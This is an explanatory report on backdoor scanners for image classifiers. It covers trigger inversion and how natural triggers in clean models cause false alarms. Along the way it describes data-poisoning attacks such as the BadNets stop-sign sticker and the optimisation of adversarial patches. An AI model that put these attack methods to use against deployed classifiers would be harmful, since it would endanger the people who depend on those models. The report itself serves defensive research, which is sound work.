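# Natural triggers in clean image classifiers and the false alarms they cause in backdoor scanners

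## How backdoor scanners work and what counts as a false positive

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as kinds of traffic sign. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone has deliberately put into such a network. The network handles ordinary pictures normally, but when a picture carries a particular mark, called the trigger, it outputs a class the attacker chose. A backdoor scanner is a program that inspects a trained model and reports whether it has a backdoor. Many scanners search for a small mark that sends many pictures to one class,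 but models nobody has tampered with can have such marks too.

The usual example of a backdoor is a sticker on a stop sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto some of the stop signs in a set of US traffic-sign photographs, relabelled those pictures as speed-limit signs, and trained a standard sign-recognition network on the altered and unaltered pictures together. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On signs without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on the original pictures. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

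A network like this is a poisoned model, and the yellow square is a planted trigger, one that somebody deliberately taught the model. Stop signs are the victim class, the class the marked pictures really belong to, and speed-limit signs are the target class. A clean model is a classifier trained by a normal procedure on data nobody tampered with.

### What the scanner's user has to work with

Gu and colleagues considered two kinds of customer, one who pays an outside company to train a network and one who downloads a trained network and adapts it. Both receive a file of weights and would naturally check it by measuring accuracy on held-out pictures. A poisoned model passes this check because none of those pictures has the sticker on it.

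The customer usually can't search the training pictures for yellow squares either, because the supplier keeps them. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) gives the example of a government agency that buys a trained model with no right to see the training set. The TrojAI programme, launched in 2019 by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started from the same situation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because so many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories.

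The customer does have the weights and a few clean images. Yang and colleagues assume a small set from every class, which the customer can collect independently. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a scanner for classifiers built on the image-and-text model CLIP, needs only about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the classifier's subject matter. The weights let the customer search for triggers by computing gradients, which measure how the output would shift if a given pixel changed slightly.

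Backdoor scanners have to assume something about what planted triggers are like. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor in the training data is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs there naturally. Someone who has only the model is hardly better placed to tell them apart. The most common assumption is about the trigger's size.

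### Stamping a trigger and searching for one

In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote down the stamping of a trigger as a formula that most later scanners have kept or adapted:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d

Here x is the original image and x′ the stamped one. The pattern d gives a colour for each pixel, and the mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the pixel stays as it was, at 1 the pattern's colour replaces it, and values in between blend the two. The size of the trigger is the sum of the mask values. One of the planted triggers in *Neural Cleanse* was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of a 32-by-32 picture of a German traffic sign. Its mask is 1 at 16 positions and 0 at the other 1,008, so its size is 16.

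A trigger's attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. The rate depends on which images are counted, because a trigger fitted to a few images will have a higher success rate on those than on others. For this reason, Tao, Shen and colleagues measured it in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* on images they had not used to construct the trigger.

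Trigger inversion is the attempt to recover a trigger from the model alone. The scanner does not know whether there is a backdoor or which class it would target, so it treats each class in turn as a suspect:

1. Pick a class t and gather clean images of the other classes.
2. Stamp all of them with the same provisional mask and pattern, run the model f on the results, and compute ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ·|m|. The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the model assigns the stamped images to t. The second is the size of the mask, multiplied by a weight λ.
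3. Use the gradients to change m and d a little so that the total falls, and repeat many times. A larger λ presses for a smaller mask, a smaller λ for more reliable misclassification. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images ended up in class t.
4. Record the size of the final mask and go on to the next class.

The search produces one candidate trigger for every class, whether or not the class has a backdoor. Some mask can always cause the model to predict the target class, even if it has to cover most of the image. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the search took 5.2 hours on a single GPU.

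The candidate trigger for the true target class may not look like the trigger the attacker planted. The scanner searches for the smallest trigger that works, and a model trained on the full trigger often learns to respond to only part of it. In one face-recognition model, the attacker's square had a size of 3,481, while the trigger recovered by the scanner had a size of 311 and was in a different part of the image. Both triggers activated the same internal units.

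### From a small trigger to a verdict

The scanner then compares the trigger sizes of all the classes. If one class needs a far smaller trigger than the rest, Neural Cleanse reports the model as poisoned and names that class as the target. It measures "far smaller" with an anomaly index, which is how far a class's trigger size is from the median, in units of typical spread. Under the common rule, as Tao and colleagues state it, a model counts as backdoored if the search can find an exceptionally small trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* optimises a different quantity but also relies on an outlying class to detect a backdoor.

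Part of the reasoning behind this is close to arithmetic. Let δ(t) be the size of the smallest trigger that sends images of all other classes to t. If an attacker has taught the model a trigger T that does this, then δ(t) cannot exceed the size of T, because T itself is one of the triggers that work. Wang and colleagues then add that the size of T is much smaller than δ(i) for every class i that the attacker left alone:

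δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ min δ(i)

There is no proof that a much smaller trigger indicates a backdoor. The inference rests on two empirical assumptions, that planted triggers are small and that clean classes need large ones. A scanner can miss backdoors if the first assumption fails and raise false alarms if the second does.

The argument for expecting planted triggers to be small is that attackers want to escape notice. In the *Neural Cleanse* experiments, the planted triggers covered about 1% to 7% of the image. But attackers can also use large triggers. Some poisoned models in TrojAI respond to a colour filter over the whole photograph, such as a sepia tone, which no compact patch describes. The scanner may miss a trigger this large, but that does not by itself cause it to flag a clean model.

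The scanner infers that a small trigger was planted, which assumes that ordinary training leaves clean classes needing large triggers. Planted triggers are small, but the inference is safe only if small triggers have no other source. The assumption is plausible because a network that was never taught a shortcut from stop signs to speed-limit signs should need a large change to the image to confuse them. Early evidence also seemed to support it. All six poisoned models that Wang and colleagues examined had an anomaly index above 3, and all the matching clean models stayed below the cut-off of 2. But there were only five different clean models, since two of the poisoned models came from the same original.

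Tao and colleagues found a counterexample in a normally trained model they downloaded for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They searched for a trigger that makes the model classify sea turtles as kangaroos, and found one that flipped 70% of the unseen turtle images. It changes 822 pixels, under 2% of a standard 224-by-224 image, which makes it about as small as the triggers attackers plant. On the same model and class pair, the search from Neural Cleanse had returned a trigger of about 27,000 pixels that flipped only 28%. A scanner measures the smallest trigger its search finds, which may not be the smallest that exists, so a weak search can make clean classes look safer than they are. Some of the early support for the premise may come from weak searches.

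A natural trigger is a trigger that works on a clean model. The rest of this report covers natural triggers and what happens to a scanner's verdict when even clean classes do not need large triggers.

### Universal and class-specific triggers

Neural Cleanse looks for universal triggers, which work on images of every class. The turtle trigger is class-specific, so it works only on images of one victim class (Reese and colleagues call the two kinds "global" and "class-conditional"). Attackers can plant either kind, but a class-specific trigger takes more care, because a model that has learned to connect a sticker with speed-limit signs tends to apply the connection to other signs too. Yang and colleagues call this collateral damage. The TrojAI organisers countered it by also stamping the trigger on training images of other classes and leaving their labels correct, so that the network had to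 learn the combination of trigger and victim class.

To look for class-specific triggers, a scanner runs the inversion on images of a single victim class, which makes clean models harder to clear. A trigger that works on all classes works on each of them, so the smallest class-specific trigger cannot be larger than the smallest universal one, and it may be much smaller. The scanner also has to run many more searches. A model with 43 classes, the number in the German traffic-sign benchmark, needs 43 universal searches but 43 × 42 = 1,806 class-specific ones.

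### Two kinds of false positive

Scanners check whether a model has a planted backdoor and which class the backdoor targets, and they can be wrong about either. A model-level false positive is a clean model that the scanner reports as poisoned. A label-level false positive is a benign class that it reports as a backdoor's target. A false negative is a poisoned model that the scanner reports as clean, or a target class that it fails to flag.

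On a clean model, any label-level false positive is also a model-level one, because flagging any class means reporting the model as backdoored. On a poisoned model, that report is correct even if some of the flagged classes are benign. In *Neural Cleanse*, for example, the poisoned 1,283-class face model produced 23 label-level false positives alongside the one true target, but no model-level false positive. A scanner can even flag only a benign class in a poisoned model, which gives a correct model-level verdict but misses the backdoor. Published model-level detection rates do not show how often that happens.

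The two rates also have different denominators, clean models for one and benign classes for the other, so the model-level rate can be high even when the label-level rate is low. If each benign class had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a clean model with 43 classes would have a 35% chance of at least one. With 1,806 class-specific searches, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, that chance would be 84%. Real classes are not independent, and a scanner that looks for outliers compares each class with the others, so actual rates can be quite different. Still, the more searches a scanner runs, the rarer small natural triggers have to be for a clean model to pass.

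Natural triggers also cause scanners to miss real backdoors. Yang and colleagues point out that in a poisoned model, a benign class with strong features can score about as high as the true target. The target then no longer stands out, so a scanner that looks for a single outlier reports nothing.

Scanner designers have been rather relaxed about false alarms. Wang and colleagues saw no practical problem in their 23 mistaken labels, because those classes really were easier to attack than the rest and the user might want to know. That is fair as a warning about vulnerability, but the report of a planted backdoor is still false. *Isolate Trigger* (2025), which describes another inversion-based scanner, defends the general attitude on the grounds that missing a backdoored class is far worse than flagging a benign one, and says most scanners therefore lean towards flagging. This is easy to accept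 when the false alarm is one extra class in a model that is poisoned anyway. If the model is clean, the user may discard something that was hard to obtain, or try to repair it with methods that usually reduce accuracy. Reese and colleagues note that this loss of accuracy brings no benefit if there was no backdoor.

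## What makes a trigger natural

Defining a natural trigger as one that works on a clean model does not specify what counts as working. If someone pastes a large photograph of a cat over a photograph of a dog, a good classifier will label the image "cat", and that is not a weakness. A useful definition has to exclude such cases but include the sticker on the stop sign.

### Four properties

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, require four things of what they call a backdoor vulnerability:

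1. The model classifies ordinary images accurately.
2. Adding the trigger makes the model output the target class.
3. The same trigger does this for most images of the victim class, or of all classes if the trigger is universal.
4. A person who looks at the triggered image still sees the original class.

The first property excludes inaccurate models. If a network already mistakes many stop signs for speed-limit signs, almost any sticker will seem to work as a trigger. Reese and colleagues had this problem throughout the TrojAI programme, where detectors often reported ordinary misclassification as a backdoor. The fourth property allows visible triggers. Anyone can see a Post-it note on a stop sign, but the sign is still obviously a stop sign.

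Tao, Cheng and colleagues write the properties as three inequalities. Let f be the model, g the function that adds the trigger to an image, y the correct label and t the target class. H is an imaginary function that classifies images the way a person would. As before, ℓ is the classification loss, and E means the average over images:

E[ℓ(f(x), y)] ≤ η

E[ℓ(f(g(x)), t)] ≤ τ

E[ℓ(H(g(x)), H(x))] ≤ γ

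The thresholds η, τ and γ are small numbers. The second inequality covers both the second and third properties because it averages over all the victim images with g fixed.

Nobody can compute H, so for practical use they replace the last inequality with a limit on how much the trigger changes the image:

φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

Here h converts an image into a description that suits the type of trigger, φ measures the distance between two descriptions, and β is the largest distance allowed. For a stamped patch, h leaves the image as it is and φ counts the changed pixels. A colour filter changes every pixel, so h can instead reduce the image to the mean and standard deviation of its pixel values. In the experiments, β was the size of a planted trigger of the same type, so a patch found on a clean model counted as a natural trigger only if it was no larger than the corresponding patch in a known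 attack.

### When a small change is not a mistake

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) give a good test of the definition in *EX-RAY*. They downloaded a clean ImageNet model and found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that makes it classify 78% of hummingbird images as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch sits in the top left corner of the photograph and visibly contains a junco's eye and beak.

A person asked to name the bird would still say hummingbird, because the patch covers little more than 1% of a standard ImageNet picture and leaves the hummingbird in full view. The patch therefore has the fourth property, even though the picture now contains a bit of junco, which arguably makes the model partly right.

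Whether the junco patch has the third property depends on how strictly one reads "most". On each image where the patch fails, the junco class has a probability of at most one half, so the usual cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Since the patch fails on 22% of images, the average loss is at least 0.15. Tao, Cheng and colleagues do not fix a value for τ, so the patch could qualify under a loose threshold but not a strict one. Liu and colleagues count it as a natural trigger, which seems sensible because a 78% success rate would be enough for an attacker.

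In another, harder example of theirs, a clean TrojAI model had two classes of artificial traffic sign that were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A scanner called ABS, which also works by trigger inversion, found a small trigger that turned one sign into the other, and the trigger resembled the target sign's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as poisoned.

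This trigger is about as small as a planted one, so it passes the distance limit. But if it is placed where the symbol belongs, a person might also read the altered sign as the other sign, in which case the model has not made a mistake. The number of changed pixels is a poor substitute for human judgement when the classes differ by only a few pixels.

The distance limit can also be too generous because attackers sometimes use very large triggers. In a composite attack, the attacker combines two ordinary images, and the trigger can take up half the picture. Tao, Cheng and colleagues therefore allowed natural triggers of this type to be equally large. The resulting triggers worked on an average of 99.95% of images across 20 clean models. They call this unsurprising, because half an image from another class will very likely change the classifier's answer.

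It is doubtful whether such a trigger has the fourth property. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the planted version, in which an airplane added to a picture of a car might make the model answer "cat", which is wrong for both halves. On a clean model, the pasted half may show the target class. The model's answer then reasonably describes half the picture, and people might well give the same one.

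Liu and colleagues use the term even more broadly. They say that if someone replaces 80% of an image with a picture of another class, the replaced area can count as a natural trigger. The four-property definition excludes this case because a person would also see the new class. The example still explains why they regard natural triggers as inevitable: any model that can tell two classes apart must respond to some feature that distinguishes them, and someone can paste that feature into an image.

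A patch can also cause errors by hiding the object. A black rectangle over most of a stop sign may change the model's answer, but a person could no longer read the sign either. Reese and colleagues tested for this on TrojAI traffic-sign models. They compared patches optimised to cause errors with three substitutes: a black patch, a patch of random noise and a picture of a sign outside the model's classes.

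In the background, black and noise patches had no effect at any size. On the sign itself, the substitutes did cause errors, and black patches caused the most among them, so some of the effect there comes from covering the sign. But the optimised patch did best in every comparison. At the smallest size, 5–15% of the sign, noise patches and foreign signs almost always had success rates below 10%, though a few black patches did better. A patch that works no better than a black one of the same size and position is probably just covering the object.

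### Adversarial examples and universal perturbations

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a trained model misclassifies it. The alteration is usually made for one image. An alteration that makes the model label one photograph of a panda "gibbon" may not change its label for another photograph, so it lacks the third property.

Taken literally, the formal definition would admit every model with ordinary adversarial examples. It allows g to be any function from images to images. This covers planted triggers that use a fixed rule to compute a different pattern for each image, but it also covers the rule "calculate an adversarial example for this image". Tao, Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by searching only among a few simple forms of g, such as a mask and a pattern. The problem does not arise for a patch that stays the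 same on every image.

Universal adversarial perturbations are much closer to natural triggers than perturbations made for a single image. A universal perturbation is one alteration, typically a faint pattern over the whole picture, that makes a model misclassify a large share of all images. According to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), the only technical difference between the two kinds is that the same universal perturbation must be used on every image. Any cut-off for how many images it must fool is arbitrary.

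Tao, Cheng and colleagues distinguish universal perturbations from their own triggers because a universal perturbation has no particular target class and is limited to small changes to each pixel. The original method does not choose a target class, but *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports that most of the altered images still ended up in a few dominant classes. Later methods let the attacker choose the target. For example, *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes what are effectively class-specific triggers, which send images of one selected class to another selected class while a person can still recognise the original object.

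This leaves the limit on pixel changes, which separates universal perturbations from patches but not from natural triggers in general. A patch can change a few pixels by any amount, while a universal perturbation changes nearly all of them slightly. Tao, Cheng and colleagues' catalogue includes triggers that change nearly every pixel slightly, such as a faint pattern blended into the whole image. So a universal perturbation with a chosen target, found on a clean model, has all four properties and is a natural trigger. But many natural triggers are patches, which fall outside the usual definition of a universal perturbation.

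### The same trigger with different histories

Tao, Cheng and colleagues intentionally define the four properties without reference to how the model came to respond to the trigger. They compare backdoors to security holes in ordinary software, which an attacker can use whether a programmer left them by mistake or someone put them there on purpose. In their view, only tampering separates a planted trigger from a natural one, so calling a trigger "natural" or "planted" is a claim about the model's history.

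A planted trigger may differ little from a natural one. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards answering "cat". Every altered training picture was still a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat, and the researchers ask whether a detector should flag such pictures at all.

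Suppose a careless collector gets all the cat pictures for a dataset from a website about cats in hats. A malicious collector chooses exactly the same pictures, knowing that a hat will then work as a trigger. Neither of them edits a picture or changes a label. If they also train their networks identically, the networks will have the same weights. The hat is a natural trigger in the careless collector's network and a planted one in the malicious collector's, but no one could tell which is which by inspecting the networks.

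Most attacks are more obvious than this. Stop signs with yellow squares, all labelled "speed limit", are unlikely to get into a dataset by accident, and in such cases the model's behaviour may contain traces of the trigger's origin. But because of cases like the hats, "natural" can't be defined by the finished network alone.

Whether it matters how a trigger arose depends on what the user wants to know. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some ordinary feature of the data would make a more effective trigger than the attacker's, a defence has no basis for singling out the attacker's. That is right for someone who wants a model that is hard to fool, but a buyer deciding whether to trust the supplier has good reason to care whether the trigger was planted. Liu and colleagues take the buyer's view. They say that nobody should blame a model's creators for natural backdoors and that users can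 keep such a model and use it with care, whereas a model with a planted backdoor is malicious and unfit for use.

### Competing names

The disagreement about origin has also led to different terms. Tao, Wang and colleagues wrote of "natural backdoors" in 2022 but used "inherent backdoors" in the published version of the same study two years later. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" in their main discussion because, they argue, "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model. Their argument is sound, since a model can have a weakness that nobody has used or noticed, but they still use "natural trojans" in their executive summary and several headings.

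They also use a different definition. For them, a natural vulnerability that comes from training is an input feature that someone can alter to change the model's answer without changing the true class. Their example is a model that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools in aerial photographs. An adversary could build a soccer field on a military base so that the model mistakes the base for a school. This meets their definition because the true class is still a military base. But an analyst might be fooled as well, in which case the example would lack Tao, Cheng and colleagues' fourth property.

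Their definition also does not require a target class. In a trial on satellite images, they found that a model's error rate on military facilities was significantly different for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning, and they counted the time of day as a vulnerability. The time of day may well be a vulnerability, but it is hardly a trigger, because it does not send the images to any particular class.

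Other papers define natural backdoors differently. *Isolate Trigger* applies the term to any conditions that cause a model to misjudge, including those behind repeated accidents of self-driving cars on particular stretches of road. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that process computer code, is much stricter. It reserves the term for features, such as a variable name, that occur in the training data and that the model has wrongly learned to associate with a label. It excludes universal perturbations, which attackers construct by optimisation and which need not correspond to anything in the data.

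The difficulty with the strict usage is that Chen and colleagues also find their triggers by optimisation. They reply that the search only reveals what the model had already learned from the data. That may be true, but it has to be shown for each trigger, and some triggers give little sign of it. For one pair of classes, Tao, Cheng and colleagues found a trigger on a vision transformer that showed features of the target class, but the one they found on an older type of network looked like random pixels. Both triggers work on clean models, so both are natural in the ordinary sense, but only the first recognisably resembles something in the training pictures.

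"Natural backdoor" can also mean a backdoor that an attacker plants using a real object as the trigger, rather than one found in a clean model. To study such attacks without photographing thousands of scenes, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched the public collections ImageNet and Open Images for everyday objects that already appear alongside many others. Jeans, for example, appear in pictures of skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. An attacker could take existing photographs of tables with a pencil on them, change their label from "table" to "chair", and train a model for which a pencil is the trigger.

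In such a dataset the photographs are natural, but someone has deliberately changed the labels, so a model trained on it is poisoned and the pencil is a planted trigger. Wenger and colleagues report that natural backdoors evade existing defences, but by "natural backdoors" they mean planted ones that use ordinary objects as triggers. Their result therefore doesn't show how scanners treat clean models.

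## Small patches that work on clean classifiers, and how strong they are

Researchers studying adversarial examples had found natural triggers in ordinary classifiers before the first scanners for planted triggers appeared. They wanted to know whether a single fixed change could make a network misclassify most pictures.

### From faint patterns to stickers

The method in *Universal adversarial perturbations* builds such a change by going through a set of pictures one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change the network's answer for a picture, the method adds the smallest change that would, then trims the pattern if it has become too strong. In one set of experiments, no pixel could change by more than 10 brightness levels out of 255, which is barely visible.

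The researchers fitted patterns to 10,000 ImageNet pictures for each of six networks, and the patterns changed the answer on 78% to 94% of 50,000 other pictures. For one network, GoogLeNet, a pattern fitted to only 500 pictures still changed the answer on more than 30% of the 50,000, even though those 500 pictures covered at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These rates count any change of answer, so they would probably be lower for a target class chosen in advance.

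One network can have many such patterns. When the researchers shuffled the pictures and ran the method again on GoogLeNet, the new patterns looked similar but hardly correlated pixel by pixel. A pattern made for one network can also work on others. The one for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on more than half of the pictures. So a second scan of a clean model may well return a different trigger, and the same natural trigger may turn up in models from unrelated suppliers.

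In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced part of the picture with a brightly coloured sticker, without trying to hide the change. They optimised the sticker until ordinary ImageNet networks classified the picture as "toaster" whatever else was in view. In one test, VGG16 classified a photo of a table with a banana and a notebook on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance, and can print the same sticker for anyone to use.

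A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, worked far less well than the optimised patch. Brown and colleagues suspect that this has to do with how people label the training data. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one label, so the network has to learn which object is the most prominent. An optimised patch can be more prominent to the network than any real object.

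A patch that has to work on every picture, at any position and for a chosen class must be considerably larger than an attack on a single picture. Earlier work had fooled a network on most 32-by-32 pictures by changing one pixel, but it used a separate change for each picture and had no chosen target. A patch that meets all these demands can still be small by the standards of planted triggers, which covered about 1% to 7% of the image in the *Neural Cleanse* experiments. *LaVAN* (2018) describes patches of visible noise that cover 2% of the pixels, stay off the main object, and fool the Inception v3 network on many pictures and at many positions. It appeared a year before Neural Cleanse, which relies on the assumption that clean classes need large triggers.

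### Why a scan of a clean model is a patch attack

The calculations behind patches and scanners are nearly the same. Brown and colleagues look for the patch p that maximises

E[log Pr(t | A(p, x, l, s))]

Here x is a picture and t the target class. The function A rotates or resizes the patch by s and pastes it into the picture at location l. The average E runs over pictures, locations and transformations. Trigger inversion, on the other hand, looks for the mask m and pattern d whose stamped pictures x′ minimise

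E[ℓ(f(x′), t)] + λ·|m|

The usual classification loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, −log Pr(t | x′). If the patch's position and size are fixed, A is the same as the stamping formula with m set to 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it. Maximising the log-probability is then the same as minimising the loss. The only difference is that the scanner also optimises the mask and penalises its size.

A patch attacker fixes the patch's size and tries to flip as many pictures as possible, while a scanner searches for the smallest trigger that flips a fixed share of pictures. *BEAGLE* (2023), a study of how to reconstruct attacks from poisoned models, describes trigger inversion as a search for universal perturbations that flip clean images to a target class.

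Results about patches also apply to scanners. If a patch flips 90% of pictures on average across random locations, it must flip at least 90% at some location, because an average cannot exceed its largest value. Fixed at that location, the patch is a trigger of the kind a scanner searches for. So if a patch works on a clean model, a perfect search of that model would find a trigger no larger than the patch at the same success rate.

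The scanner's measure of size also allows faint patterns. On a 224-by-224 picture, a mask of 0.04 at every pixel allows changes of up to about 10 brightness levels. The mask's values add up to about 2,000, roughly the same as for an opaque square of 45 by 45 pixels. Blending cannot reproduce every universal perturbation exactly, because the change also depends on the original pixel, but a scanner could find a similar pattern.

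On a clean model, a scanner carries out a patch attack and reports a backdoor if the attack works too well. *Universal Soldier* (2023) tested the search on a small handwritten-digit network with one backdoored class. The search tended to find the planted trigger for that class and strokes typical of the digit for the clean classes. The paper warns that traffic signs and larger datasets may have class features strong enough for the search to find changes as small as a planted trigger.

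The overlap also makes scanners miss backdoors. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, observe that Neural Cleanse often fails to find the planted trigger because it gets stuck on a chance adversarial trigger with similar properties.

### Natural triggers in downloaded models

Tao, Cheng and colleagues looked for natural triggers in 54 clean models downloaded from trusted sources, 40 of them image classifiers and 14 text classifiers. They drew 20 of the image classifiers at random from the 36 ImageNet models on the official website of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and 20 from 32 models for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

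For the image classifiers they began with 11 known backdoor attacks. They wrote each attack's trigger as a formula with adjustable numbers, such as the mask and pattern of a patch, and optimised these numbers on the clean model. Most searches used 300 pictures for an ImageNet model and 100 for a CIFAR-10 model. The quantity to minimise was the classification loss plus a weighted penalty of the form

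k·(size/β)^b, with b > 1

where k is a constant and β is the same size limit as before, that of the planted trigger. The penalty climbs steeply as the trigger approaches this limit, but costs little well below it. Neural Cleanse charges the same amount for every pixel and so keeps pressing for a smaller mask. This search has less reason to do that, and can use the available space to flip more pictures.

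They tried five or six random target classes for universal triggers, and three to five random pairs of classes for class-specific ones. They measured the success rate of each universal trigger on the whole test set, and of each class-specific trigger on all test pictures of the victim class.

The clearest example is a patch for the VGG16 network from the PyTorch website. It changes 0.9% of the picture, about as many pixels as a 22-by-22 square, and makes the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures to one class. The planted trigger used for comparison, from a poisoned ImageNet model, covers 4.6%. Anyone with a copy of the clean model could therefore attack it with a patch a fifth the size of the planted trigger, without tampering with the training.

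On the CIFAR-10 models, universal patches had an average success rate of 88.31%, ranging from 75.89% to 95.54% across models. These figures use each model's best result among the random targets, so they overstate how easily a typical class can be attacked. But the best result matters for a scanner, because one class with a very small trigger is enough to set off an alarm.

The success rates varied considerably with the type of trigger. The table gives averages over the 20 CIFAR-10 models. Its class-specific figures come from the earlier version of the study, by Tao, Wang and colleagues.

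| What the trigger does | Universal | Class-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a few pixels with a fixed patch | 88.31% | 94.52% |
| Places a patch whose position and pattern depend on the picture | 83.58% | 89.22% |
| Blends a faint pattern into the whole picture | 86.39% | 94.67% |
| Adds a second picture like a reflection in glass | 79.72% | 83.92% |
| Adds faint stripes | 68.65% | 73.45% |
| Applies a colour filter | 67.99% | 68.31% |
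| Bends the picture slightly | 31.50% | 44.50% |

Class-specific triggers do better in every row, as expected. On the ImageNet models, however, nearly all the universal patches had success rates above 80%, while the class-specific ones were generally lower. Tao, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of class pairs. A class-specific trigger exploits whatever the model uses to tell two classes apart, and for some pairs the model has learned this well. A scanner that tests every pair will include the easiest ones, so the lower success rates on random pairs offer little protection against false alarms.

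The only clear failure is in the last row of the table. The search found no reliable natural equivalent of WaNet, an attack that warps the picture slightly so that straight lines bend. Tao, Cheng and colleagues conclude that natural triggers of this type do not occur, and suggest that this is because such distortions don't happen in the real world. A weak search could also explain the result, but this is less likely because they had first tried their method on poisoned models, where it recovered planted triggers, including warps. If the finding holds for other datasets, a reliable warping trigger would be much better evidence of tampering than a reliable patch.

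They also found a type of natural trigger that none of the 11 attacks uses. It changes how strongly fine, regular detail appears in the picture, which leaves a pattern like raindrops or ripples. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models, it sent an average of 89.40% of all pictures to the chosen class.

### How to read the count of 315

Tao, Cheng and colleagues report 315 natural triggers in total, with at least one in every model. They ran three existing scanners on the same downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24 triggers, ABS found 53, and the improved search by Tao, Shen and colleagues found 65.

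Everything the scanners found was a patch, while the 315 triggers include filters, reflections, blended patterns and other types that the scanners were not built to find. The numbers therefore do not show that the scanners missed 250 or more triggers of the kind they look for. A comparison restricted to patches would better measure the scanners' sensitivity. The figures 24, 53 and 65 are also not counts of false alarms, because a scanner can find a trigger but not report a backdoor if the trigger is too large or too similar in size to those of other classes.

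The total is a little uncertain. The 2022 version of the study also gives 315, but for 56 models, including two that analyse computer programs. The study reports working triggers in those two models as well, yet the total stayed the same when they were dropped. The total also depends on the success rate required for a trigger to count, which is described only as "high".

The patches are stronger evidence than the finding that every model has at least one natural trigger. For the CIFAR-10 models, the half-picture triggers of the composite attack are enough to guarantee that finding. A patch no larger than a planted one could fool even the most resistant of these models on three-quarters of its test pictures.

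### Vision transformers

All 40 classifiers were convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbouring regions of the picture. These results might not apply to the many newer classifiers that are vision transformers, because those split the picture into tiles and let each tile use information from all the others.

Tao, Cheng and colleagues trained one transformer on CIFAR-10 and searched for a trigger that would make it classify dogs as cats, the pair they tested. The trigger they found had a success rate of 80.40% on the transformer and 72.40% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but triggers found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer.

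More recent measurements on ImageNet also suggest that transformers are vulnerable. *IAP* (2025) proposes less visible patches and uses Brown and colleagues' patch attack as a baseline. The older attack succeeded 97.9% of the time on Swin Tiny, a small transformer, compared with 99.1% on VGG16 and 99.8% on ResNet-50.

*STRAP-ViT* (2026) tests a defence for transformers against square patches 40 to 50 pixels wide. Such a patch covers about 3% to 5% of a standard 224-by-224 picture, roughly as much as the planted ImageNet trigger above. In one comparison the defence raised accuracy under attack by 75 points, to 77.9%, so the undefended transformer classified only about 3% of the attacked pictures correctly. That low accuracy includes errors into any class, while a scanner would need a patch that sends most pictures to the same class. Still, the result strongly suggests that transformers have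 small natural triggers.

How a vision transformer was pretrained seems to affect how well patches work against it. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) adapted four transformers to decide whether a picture shows a person, then optimised patches that made them miss people. The patches succeeded 40.04% of the time against a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and 66.40% of the time against the same design pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. Against DINO, which was pretrained on pictures without labels, they succeeded 99.97% of the time.

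However, these patches covered 30% to 60% of the picture. A patch that large may simply hide the person, and with only two classes, any error counts as a success. The success rates therefore don't show how well triggers would work at the small sizes that scanners flag.

### Trying to train the triggers away

Extra training can weaken natural triggers, but often not by much. *Universal adversarial perturbations* took a network that its pattern had fooled on 93.7% of pictures and trained it further on a mixture of ordinary and altered pictures. A new pattern computed for the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2%.

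Tao, Cheng and colleagues tested five ImageNet models that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. At the weaker training settings, patches within the size limit still had success rates above 70%. At the strongest setting, the search needed a patch larger than the limit, so the model had no valid natural trigger. But that model's accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normal model.

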